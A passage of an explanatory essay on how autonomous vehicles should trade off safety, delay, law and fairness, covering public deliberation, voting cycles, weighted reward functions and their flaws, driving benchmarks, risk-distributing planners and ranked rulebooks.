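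The difference from preference learning appears when the designer has left something out. Suppose an AV's software has a variable for how closely the vehicle passes a cyclist but none for how long it stays behind one. Riders' ratings can keep adjusting the weight on passing distance without revealing the omission, which a cyclist's complaint can quickly reveal. Some complaints question whether the vehicle should be there at all. The 2020 version quotes Phoenix residents on Waymo's test cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

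Dobbe and colleagues also ask whether people can leave a system (exit) or change it by speaking up (voice). A rider who dislikes a robotaxi can take a bus, but a cyclist it follows can avoid it only by avoiding the street, so voice matters more to people outside the car. If people can't agree, Dobbe and colleagues want not building the system to remain an option. They offer a way to organise deliberation but don't specify when dissent must lead to a change in the software. People with free time and good contacts at city hall complain more effectively than others, so a developer who simply follows complaints would serve them first.

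### Choosing without a correct ranking

An AV behind a cyclist has to follow or pass before anyone can finish deliberating, and its software makes the same choice whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose it crosses the solid line when this saves 100 seconds but not when it saves 20. Somewhere in between is a threshold, the minimum time saving for which the AV will cross the line. Every deployed AV contains thresholds like this, even if nobody wrote them down. One could therefore object that it is pointless to call the values incomparable, since designers have to compare them anyway and might as well do it carefully.

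Roff (2018) makes a related complaint in *The folly of trolleys*. She argues that the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to sacrifice when somebody must die, has distracted experts from many other design choices that matter far more morally.

The objection does show that designers cannot be neutral. Banning AVs doesn't avoid the trade-off either, because human drivers also accept some danger to save time. But choosing an option doesn't show that it was better. Someone who becomes a lawyer hasn't shown that law is the better career, and setting the switching point at 60 seconds doesn't show that 60 is correct. If following and crossing are on a par, a designer can rationally choose either, and no further calculation will justify the choice to a person who wanted the other. The designer can still tell that person who picked the number, why, and how to get it changed.

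Developers should still choose carefully between options that are on a par. Suppose a developer's AVs follow cyclists smoothly. One software update makes them cross the line to pass instead, and the next makes them follow again, but with jolts. Each update replaces one option with another on a par with it, yet the final version is worse for the rider than the first and better for nobody. A developer that kept no record of its earlier choices might not notice.

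### Driving as part of roads, and roads as part of cities

Thomas Gilbert, who co-wrote *Hard Choices*, gives a more definite answer to who should choose in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021). He observes that braking, turning and signalling are parts of driving, that driving is one of several things people do on roads, along with walking, cycling and taking the bus, and that roads are one part of a city. He concludes that nobody can say what good driving is without some idea of a good road and a good neighbourhood.

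Gilbert's main illustration is the stop sign. A driver sees it as an instruction to halt, but the planner who put it there had already decided what kind of junction it should be and how cars should fit in with everyone else. Gilbert thinks a fleet of AVs will be more like the sign than like a driver, because the fleet will change how traffic works for everybody. He cites simulations in which AVs could control motorway bottlenecks once they made up 10 per cent of the traffic.

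He also considers an owner who teaches a personal AV to merge, cruise and pass cyclists by demonstrating each task until the car performs it exactly as the owner wants. Even if this worked safely, the training would capture only the value of driving to one person, and would leave out whether the city wants fewer cars downtown or better connections between rich and poor districts.

So Gilbert argues that public bodies must supply at least some of the criteria, and he names a public utilities commission, which regulates essential services, as the body to do it. In his example, an AV company that has served a suburb safely for several years proposes a fast service to the shops downtown. Planners worry that it will disrupt bus routes that low-income commuters depend on. The company offers to take over the bus routes as well, but nobody knows whether the fares would be affordable, and the planners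 could not decide what to do from the company's safety record alone, even if it were perfect.

Routing software already makes decisions of this kind. In one of Gilbert's simplified models, a person visits a shop only if the trip takes no longer than they will tolerate, so the fleet's routes determine how many customers each shop gets. In another, each person near an AV's exhaust adds a penalty that falls with the square of the distance, so someone 5 m away counts four times as much as someone 10 m away. A planner using that penalty would favour emptier streets, which might take customers away from the shops. Gilbert accepts that public control over such trade-offs raises serious concerns about fairness and accountability, but points out that the trade-offs would otherwise be "arbitrary or privately decided".

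A simpler view is that safe, lawful driving is enough. Human drivers don't have to show that they will help local shops to get a licence. Elected legislators make traffic law, and if they want quieter streets or cheaper buses, they can use speed limits, road charges and subsidies. On this view, a commission that wrote its own ideas about good neighbourhoods into driving software would be taking a decision that belongs to legislators.

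This view exposes a weakness in Gilbert's argument. Being part of something public doesn't by itself make an activity the public's to define. A city inspects restaurant kitchens, for example, without choosing the menus. But the law leaves more open than the simpler view allows. It may permit both a 1-second gap and a 2-second gap, and both a main road and a residential short cut. Human drivers make these choices differently from one another, but a fleet running one program makes the same choice thousands of times a day, which has the effect of a traffic policy. "Safe" also needs a threshold, because the turning AV is safer at 15 seconds than at 10.

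Gilbert's conclusion therefore holds best for choices whose effects add up across a fleet, such as routes, gaps and stopping places. It is weak for choices that mainly affect the rider, such as how briskly the car pulls away from a light on an empty road. Legislators could also add the missing criteria to traffic law, which would satisfy both Gilbert and those who say lawful driving is enough. Either way, the public body still has to decide what the road is for, and its members may disagree as much as road users do.

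### A voting cycle

Suppose a public body is choosing among three policies for its city's AVs. Under "flow", the cars keep traffic moving and cross a solid line when the other lane is empty. Under "literal law", they obey every rule exactly as written but otherwise drive at a normal pace. Under "caution", they slow down around people and leave extra room everywhere. A rider, a neighbourhood and a regulator each have one vote.

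| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Flow | Literal law | Caution |
| Neighbourhood | Caution | Flow | Literal law |
| Regulator | Literal law | Caution | Flow |

Each ranking is sensible. The neighbourhood, for example, puts literal law last because a queue behind a cyclist annoys the street and a car at the full speed limit frightens it. But the votes go in a circle:

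- flow beats literal law, with the votes of the rider and the neighbourhood;
- literal law beats caution, with the votes of the rider and the regulator;
- caution beats flow, with the votes of the neighbourhood and the regulator.

Each policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. It can arise even when the voters have all the facts, the terms are clear, and each voter's ranking is complete and consistent. If the body votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. But if each of three voters were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle would be only 12 in 216, or about 5.6 per cent.

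A different voting method might seem to be the cure. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and two or more voters, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it works whatever rankings the voters hold;
- it always gives a complete and consistent ranking, without cycles;
- if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group;
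- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two;
- no single voter's preferences always prevail.

The theorem does not rule out voting, but any procedure must violate at least one of its conditions. This includes systems that combine survey answers into votes and public forums that end in a ranking.

Hardly anyone would want to overrule a unanimous preference. Letting one voter always prevail is common within limits, though it sounds just as bad. For example, a regulator alone might decide whether vehicles may cross a solid line.

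A body could instead restrict the question so that cyclic preferences are unlikely. If it votes only on the gap a vehicle keeps from the car ahead, the rider might want 1.2 seconds, the regulator 1.8 and the neighbourhood 2.5. As long as each voter likes a gap less the further it is from their favourite, 1.8 seconds beats every alternative. The three policies above cannot be placed on a line like this, because each is somebody's last choice and the middle option on a line would be nobody's. Many real decisions also involve several quantities, and cycles can return when voters trade one off against another.

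Another solution is to award points by rank, but the ranking of two policies can then depend on which others are on the ballot. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the three policies tie at three points each. Adding a fourth policy, caution with needless flashing lights, breaks the tie in favour of plain caution, even if every voter ranks the new policy just below plain caution. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, caution gets six points, literal law five, flow four and the flashing lights three.

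Arrow's conditions use only the order of people's preferences and ignore their strength. Residents may fear for their children while a rider wants to save a minute, and scores from 0 to 10 could record that difference. But adding up the scores treats one person's 10 as equal to another's, which requires a common unit across people. It also gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

The last possibility is to give up on a complete ranking and put one policy above another only when every voter agrees. In this case, there is no pair of policies that all the voters rank the same way, so the method leaves every policy unranked. If any change needs unanimous support, the AVs will keep following whichever policy their developer installed first.

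## Scoring driving with weighted objectives

Developers usually implement a driving policy as a weighted sum. Engineers turn each criterion into a number, multiply it by a weight and add up the results, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. The weights determine how much of one criterion the planner will trade for another. If each second of delay adds 1 point and each metre of missing clearance adds 1,000, the planner will give a cyclist 10 cm too little room to save 101 seconds but not to save 99. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight doesn't change which path the planner picks.

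Turning a criterion into a number already involves choices. Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measure safety by drawing an ellipse around each vehicle that lengthens with speed. The area of any overlap between two ellipses lowers the path's score, and if there is no overlap, the gap between them raises it. The score uses only the worst moment, so a path with five equally near misses scores the same as a path with one.

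### The cyclist and the solid line in points

The earlier example of the AV behind the cyclist can be scored with invented penalty weights: 1 point per second of delay, 200 points for crossing the solid line, and 1,000 points for each metre by which a pass falls short of 1.5 m. Following the cyclist (A) scores 101 points, crossing the line (B) scores 200, and squeezing past with 0.8 m of room (C) scores 700. The AV follows the cyclist because that option has the lowest penalty.

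An engineer might also count the delay of every vehicle queuing behind the AV. Option A's total is then 605 points, and B has the lowest total because nobody is queuing behind the AV once it has passed the cyclist. But the five other cars are still behind the cyclist. If they stay there, their 504 seconds of delay belong in the totals for B and C as well, and A again has the lowest total.

| Delay that counts | A: follow | B: cross the line | C: pass with 0.8 m |
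|---|---|---|---|
| The AV's own | 101 | 200 | 700 |
| The whole queue's, if the other five cars get past at once | 605 | 200 | 700 |
| The whole queue's, if the other five cars stay behind the cyclist | 605 | 704 | 1,204 |

The middle row also leaves out how the other drivers get past. If all six vehicles cross the line and the engineer penalizes every crossing, B's penalty is 1,200 points. So even with the same weights, the result can change depending on whose delay and violations the engineer counts.

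These totals are based on an equal crash risk for all three options, even though B puts the AV in the oncoming lane. Suppose the penalty for a head-on collision is 10 million points. If crossing the line adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of a collision, B's total rises by 200 points, to 400 in the middle row, where it is still the lowest. If crossing adds a 1 in 20,000 chance, B's total rises by 500 points instead, and following has the lowest total. The AV would need a very accurate estimate of a very small probability to tell these cases apart.

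The shape of a penalty also matters. At 1,000 points a metre, narrowing the pass from 1.5 m to 1.4 m adds 100 points, the same as losing the last 10 cm before contact. A pass within the lane that left 1.41 m would add only 90 points and score better than following, even if only the AV's own delay counted. An engineer who dislikes that result can make the penalty steeper close to the cyclist or reject narrow passes outright.

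### How many crashes a reward function accepts

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers that used this method. The 19 included every such paper they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, plus some from respected venues on automated driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten had described its learning problem thoroughly.

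They checked for eight problems. The first four are faults:

- rewarding a style of driving instead of its results, without a safeguard (unsafe "reward shaping");
- scoring one drive above another when people agree that it is worse;
- accepting more risk than people accept;
- leaving a loophole, such as a reward for progress that a car can collect repeatedly by driving in circles.

The other four are warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, weights designers tuned until the software drove well, and an incomplete description.

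Knox and colleagues checked the order of preferences by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. For example, the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A 500 m drive that ended in a crash scored about 501 points, while a parked car scored zero. One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues said nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards.

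For the two rewards that passed, they worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. They looked for the probability of success, p, that satisfies

score when parked = p × (score for a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash halfway)

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through another trip. The distance per crash is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

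In one of the two papers, a car learned to cross a junction. It earned 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing in 4 seconds scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and staying put until the 20-second limit scores −1. Driving therefore scores better on average than waiting if more than about 83.5% of attempts succeed, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. On a route of about 20 m, that is one crash for every 110 m or so of driving.

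Under the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashed about once per kilometer would score as well as a parked one. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash at least as often as those teenagers and still score as well as a parked one.

The exact distances depend on assumptions. The junction paper also used scenes with a 60-second limit. If everything else stays the same, the longer wait lowers the score for staying put and cuts the acceptable distance to about 47 m. A lenient reward also doesn't mean the trained car will crash that often, because in most of these tasks a crash ends the trip and the chance to earn more reward. But the gap between the rewards and any tolerable standard is too large for better assumptions to close.

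Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages pointless weaving but also discourages moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research groups that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning method and one simulator but fail to measure good driving elsewhere.

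One argument for lenient penalties is that a car that is just starting to learn crashes so often that a severe penalty would teach it never to move. In support, *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with only a collision penalty barely moved, and that those trained with a richer reward that included a heavy collision penalty often drove overcautiously. Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, or starting with software that can already drive. Either would separate what the car is supposed to achieve from the help it gets while learning, but they left testing this to later research.

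### Rewards and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Some recent rewards have the same faults. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 point for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A driver that crashes halfway and stops there scores less than one that never sets off, so the reward ranks those two outcomes correctly. But the simulation continues after a collision, so a driver that hits one car and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than it would by staying put. By Knox and colleagues' formula, driving scores better than staying put as long as the driver crashes less than once per 1.25 routes.

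Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave drivers 0.25 points for each waypoint and drew the weight of the collision penalty at random for each driver. A driver with a low weight of 0.1 loses only 0.2 points in a collision at 10 m/s, less than it earns from one waypoint. The researchers deliberately varied the weight so that drivers would train among a varied population. Lenient rewards are easier to defend in simulated traffic than in a product, so anyone using this software in a real car would have to choose the collision weight again.

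Reward shaping and hand-tuned weights also persist. The reward in *CRAFT* (2026) penalizes driving in the opposite lane, even to pass an obstacle when that lane is empty. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes the constants in its speed and collision rewards as "heuristically chosen". *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn. These examples aren't a systematic sample, so they don't show whether the faults have become rarer since 2021.

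An experiment in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) complicates Knox and colleagues' advice. It removed the collision penalty and trained a car only on shaping rewards, which relied on an AI model that interprets images and text. The paper's method had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among those compared without the penalty. A reward that leaves out crashes can therefore still teach a car something about avoiding them. It remains a poor definition of good driving, because two drives that differ only in whether someone got hurt could earn the same reward.

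Researchers also use weighted scores to compare finished planners. A common benchmark, NAVSIM, gives each planner a recorded traffic scene and scores its path for the next four seconds. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the number of test scenes as 12,146 and the formula for the original version as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. According to *MORE* (2026), NC falls if the AV causes a collision, though by less if it hits a static object, and DAC falls if the AV leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress relative to a safe upper limit, TTC reflects time-to-collision, and C measures comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the score multiplies some terms so that a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, and adds the others to allow trade-offs, for example between comfort and progress.

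NAVSIM's scoring improves on the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised, because a planner that causes a serious crash scores zero for that scene. But NAVSIM averages over scenes, so high scores in other scenes can offset a crash. A car that makes no progress but stays safe and comfortable scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100. A planner that caused a serious crash in 40 per cent of scenes, or about once every ten seconds, and drove perfectly in the rest would score 60.

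No competitive planner is nearly that bad, but the trade-off also affects the top of the ranking. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners. DriveSuprim had the highest overall score, 93.5, and scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. SafeDrive scored 99.5 for avoiding them but only 91.6 overall, because it made less progress. DriveSuprim ranked higher despite losing nearly three times as many points for collisions. The results come from different papers, and the recorded traffic didn't react to either planner.

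*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which adds multiplied terms for obeying traffic lights and driving in the legal direction. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the weights in the averaged part as 5 for progress, 5 for time-to-collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and two measures of comfort. A car that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless now scores 11/16, or about 69 out of 100.

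This version also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. That is sensible when the rule is impossible to keep, for example when a lorry blocks the lane. But it also lets an empirical expectation replace a normative one, since the planner may break a rule just because one driver did. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after the benchmark's maintainers fixed this filter, so results under the same benchmark name aren't always comparable.

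Bench2Drive is a benchmark in which simulated traffic reacts to the AV. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly. A car that hits a pedestrian halfway and goes no further scores 25, which is higher than the 0 for a car that never leaves, so the score fails the same comparison as seven of the nine older rewards. Under one of the benchmark's two scoring protocols, each instance of slow driving counts separately, so a car that completes the route but drives too slowly twice scores 49, one point less than a car that completes it after hitting a pedestrian.

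SafeDrive ranked third of the eight planners on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because they say they used the protocol that reports slow driving separately. Neither benchmark's formula has a term for delay to the vehicles behind or for how the AV divides risk between its occupants and other people.

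### Two fleets with 94 deaths each

In its *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* (2026), the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences (IATSS), a Japanese research body, uses an example to show why the division of risk matters. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves under stated conditions without a human on standby. In the example, vehicles from two companies meet the same safety standards and are involved in the same number of deaths over some period.

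| | Occupants killed | Other people killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 84 | 94 |
| Company B | 1 | 93 | 94 |

An objective function that minimises total deaths gives the two fleets the same score. Many buyers would still prefer Company B. If the fleets carry equal numbers of people, a buyer is ten times as likely to die in one of Company A's vehicles as in one of Company B's. If developers compete for those buyers, the market will favour Company B.

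IATSS recommends giving the lives of people outside the vehicle at least as much priority as those of its occupants. Its main argument is that the AV created the danger by moving a heavy object at high speed, so the state should not recommend a vehicle because it protects its occupants. The guidelines also give the opposing argument that people on the pavement benefit too if AVs make society safer and richer, and that there is no rational reason to distinguish between people inside and outside the vehicle. IATSS offers its recommendation for the time being and calls for a national discussion.

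"At least as much" allows two policies. Equal priority keeps the tie. Any extra weight for outsiders favours Company A, but it can also favour a fleet that kills more people overall. If an outsider's death counts double, Company A's fleet could kill another nine occupants, for a total of 103 deaths, before it scored as badly as Company B's with 94. The counts alone also don't show each person's risk. Ten deaths among a few thousand regular riders would mean a far higher risk per person than 84 among all the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in a country.

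### A planner that distributes risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich tried to build a fair division of risk into the objective function. Their planner estimates the risk that each candidate path imposes on every road user, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network's forecasts of where others will go. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 based on American crash records. It depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is protected by a vehicle, but not on age or gender.

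The planner then compares each path with a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above the limit only if no acceptable path exists. In the researchers' example, overtaking some cyclists exceeds the limit, so the AV stays behind them however much time it loses. Among the paths that remain, the planner minimises the sum of costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The cost for risk has four parts:

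- the average risk of everyone in the scene, which they call the Bayes principle;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users (equality);
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is (maximin);
- a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally.

An invented example shows how the first two parts interact. On one path, the risks per million are 1 for the rider and 5 for the cyclist, and on another they are 3 and 4. The first path has the lower average risk, 3 compared with 3.5, but a larger difference between the two people, 4 compared with 1. With equal weights, the two parts add up to 7 for the first path and 4.5 for the second. The planner therefore chooses the second path, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 1 in a million and raises the rider's by 2.

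The equality part can also favour a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. A third path on which both people face a risk of 5 has an average of 5 and no difference, so its total of 5 beats the first path, even though the rider faces more risk and the cyclist faces no less. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Giving the average more than twice the weight of the difference would avoid the problem in this case, but would also weaken the protection against concentrating risk on one person.

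Geisslinger and his colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes against a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. The estimated risk to the AV's occupants was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other people was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for vulnerable road users.

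The crashes in the simulation support this less well. Total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and a small number of accidents. The favourable result therefore rests mostly on the kind of estimate the planner was built to minimise. Geisslinger and colleagues also left the responsibility part out of the test, because the simulated road users did not react to the AV.

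The deduction for people who helped to create the danger is the hardest part to justify. IATSS also wants less protection for them, and the deduction could discourage people from stepping out in front of AVs that always yield. But software can't reliably distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge. They never let the deduction remove all of a person's risk from the sum.

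The researchers gave all the principles equal weight in the test, but only as an example. They want road users to set the weights and the maximum risk by consensus. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the first three principles in a learned driving policy, whose designers also have to choose a weight for each.

### Putting a price on injury

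Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add outcomes together without inventing separate weights. The objective would be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected. Prices for injury and delay could perhaps be based on what people would pay to avoid them. A price for deaths already exists, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average.

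Applying the method to the cyclist example also requires a price for time. At an assumed $18 an hour, each second costs half a cent, and one death counts as much as 2.3 billion seconds, or about 74 years, of delay. In the version where B wins, its advantage over A is 405 points, or about $2. An added 1 in 5.7 million chance of death would cancel that advantage. In the same situation, these prices make crossing the line look much less attractive than the invented ones did.

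Some of the other weights are harder to set. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, time in court or even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. Progress along the route is also hard to weight. A service that always drops passengers off halfway covers the same average share of the route as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but passengers would much rather use the second.

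A more basic objection is that life has no price. IATSS accepts that life is important but notes that societies still build fast roads and railways. It recommends limited cost-benefit analysis that also considers values such as human dignity. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits already balance acceptable risk against traffic flow. But an existing trade-off isn't necessarily correct, and Chang's argument that some values share no common unit still applies to the figures.

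Prices based on willingness to pay also treat people unequally, because rich people can pay more to avoid the same danger. An AV that used individual prices would leave more room for a cyclist in a wealthy district than in a poor one. A regulator can prevent this by using one figure for everybody, and IATSS would forbid any comparison of lives by age, sex, income or social status. A single figure then reflects both what people would pay and a political decision about equality.

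The person who bears the risk is often not the one who benefits. If an AV passes a cyclist closely and saves its rider two dollars' worth of time, the total may be positive, but the cyclist receives none of it. IATSS proposes that developers and operators pay into a compensation fund in advance, and that victims or their families receive money even when the AV's choice was lawful. This answers part of the objection, but the fund pays only after an injury, and most of the cyclists who bear the risk will never be injured, so they will receive nothing.

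Another worry is that companies will treat deaths as a business expense. IATSS would judge negligence by the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If a $150 sensor prevents a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death, it saves $116 on average and the developer may leave it out. If it prevents a 1 in 50,000 chance, it saves $232 and leaving it out is negligent. The formula gives companies a reason to buy worthwhile precautions, which a vague duty to be safe might not. But the guidelines also describe meeting this standard as making "every possible effort", and a developer has not made every possible effort if it leaves out a useful sensor because it costs $34 more than it saves.

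Finally, adding up prices lets small benefits to many people outweigh a death. At $18 an hour, saving 23 million riders 101 seconds each would be worth about one life. Some people accept this kind of trade, as they do when they oppose a lower speed limit that would save lives. Others think no number of late arrivals could justify a death, so no set of weights will satisfy them, including weights learned from human ratings. They need an objective function with ranked rules, in which saving time can never compensate for breaking a safety rule.

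## Ranking rules and translating traffic law

The AV developer nuTonomy, now part of Motional, specified how its cars should drive using what its engineers called a rulebook, a set of formal rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out the mathematics.

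### Rules as measures of violation

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. The number is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and is larger for worse violations. The rulebook forbids no outcome outright, because sometimes every option breaks some rule and the car still has to pick one.

Designers therefore have to say how bad each violation is. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could give every speeding car a score of 1, but then a car that has to speed can't improve its score by speeding less. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed. The two measures can rank the same violations differently. Five seconds at 50 km/h is worse than two seconds at 65 km/h on the first measure (5 versus 2) but better on the second (25 versus 40).

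One rule can rank higher than another, in which case any improvement on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. Two rules can also be equivalent, meaning they share a rank and stand in the same relation to every other rule, or incomparable, meaning nobody has ranked them against each other. Mathematicians call an order that allows all of this a pre-order. It has to be transitive, so if clearance outranks the centre line and the centre line outranks progress, clearance outranks progress.

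To compare two manoeuvres, the software looks at every rule on which the first does worse than the second. If, for each of those rules, the first does better on some higher-ranked rule, it is at least as good as the second. If neither manoeuvre passes this test against the other, the two are incomparable. When the rules are ranked in a single line, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The software compares the manoeuvres on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

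The AV behind the cyclist needs three rules:

| Option | Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | Line (crossings) | Progress (seconds lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follow | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| B: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: pass with 0.8 m | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If the clearance rule ranks first, the line rule second and the progress rule third, the clearance rule eliminates C, the line rule eliminates B, and the AV follows the cyclist. If clearance still ranks first but progress ranks above the line rule, the AV crosses the line. Each option breaks exactly one rule, so under any complete ranking the AV picks the option that breaks the lowest-ranked rule.

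Now suppose clearance ranks above both the line and progress, but nobody has ranked those two against each other. C still loses to A and B, but the rulebook allows either A or B, so the developer chooses between them. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a specification can leave out details that "we do not care about". But the rider, the cyclist and the police all care about this choice, and they may not know that anyone has made it.

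Treating the line and progress rules as equivalent doesn't settle the choice between A and B either, until someone merges the two rules into one. The merged rule can be a weighted sum, and with the earlier weights it ranks A above B.

NuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. One of these would be a rule against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered the rest of the order open to discussion. They also argued that the priorities for safety and liability should be set by national and global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

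One simulation shows how ranking collisions by fault can change what an AV does. An AV travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in the oncoming lane and one coming the wrong way in its own lane. It can brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it will hit one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the AV swerves into the oncoming lane, where it has more distance to slow down. When collisions that are the AV's fault rank above collisions that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed. The second ranking leads to a harder crash but protects people who were driving correctly in the oncoming lane. It also protects the developer from blame, which gives the developer an interest in choosing it.

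### When a centimetre outweighs any delay

Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower-ranked rule can justify even a tiny violation of a higher-ranked one. Suppose a rule requiring 1.5 m of clearance ranks above progress, and the road leaves room to pass a cyclist with only 1.49 m. The AV would stay behind the cyclist whether that meant following for 600 m or 60 km.

The problem is worse if the top rule measures the probability of a collision. Two paths almost never have exactly the same probability, so the rules below it hardly ever affect which path the AV chooses. An AV that accepts any delay for the smallest reduction in risk might never start driving.

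Counting small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose an AV treats clearances that differ by less than 10 cm as tied, and breaks ties in favor of the narrower pass because it saves time. It then ranks a pass at 1.45 m above one at 1.5 m, and a pass at 1.4 m above one at 1.45 m. But it ranks 1.5 m above 1.4 m, because a 10 cm difference doesn't count as a tie. This cycle arises within a single car's ranking, without the disagreement that caused the three voters' cycle.

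Fixed thresholds avoid the cycle. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat each rule as passed or failed and rank paths by which rules they pass. They turn the ranking into a single reward in which each rule is worth more than all the lower ones together. With three rules, their method gives about 8.1 points for passing the top rule, 4.0 for the second and 2.0 for the third. The margins by which a path passes or fails rules only break ties between paths that pass the same rules. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart.

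This also saves computing time. A planner that tried every combination of 19 rules might have to solve more than 500,000 problems. Veer and colleagues' planner first picks the best of 7,776 rough paths, then refines it. In simulation, it produced a new plan 7 to 10 times a second. The simulations assumed correct predictions of how other vehicles would move.

The drawback of a threshold is that it treats a slight violation much like a serious one. Suppose the cyclist brakes and the AV is too close to drop back. It can pass with 1.4 m of room by crossing the line, or with 0.3 m by staying in its lane. Both passes break a 1.5 m clearance rule, but only the first also breaks the line rule, so the AV stays in its lane and passes with 0.3 m. A second rule at the top of the ranking, requiring at least 1 m, would prevent this, but the designer has to think of the case in advance.

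Another response is to sort rules into classes of equal rank and rank the classes strictly, as Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) do in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. Their controller first looks for a way to keep every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes rules according to their priority and tries to keep the violations small. The same method can grade a drive afterwards, failing it if the controller can find another drive that violates the rules less.

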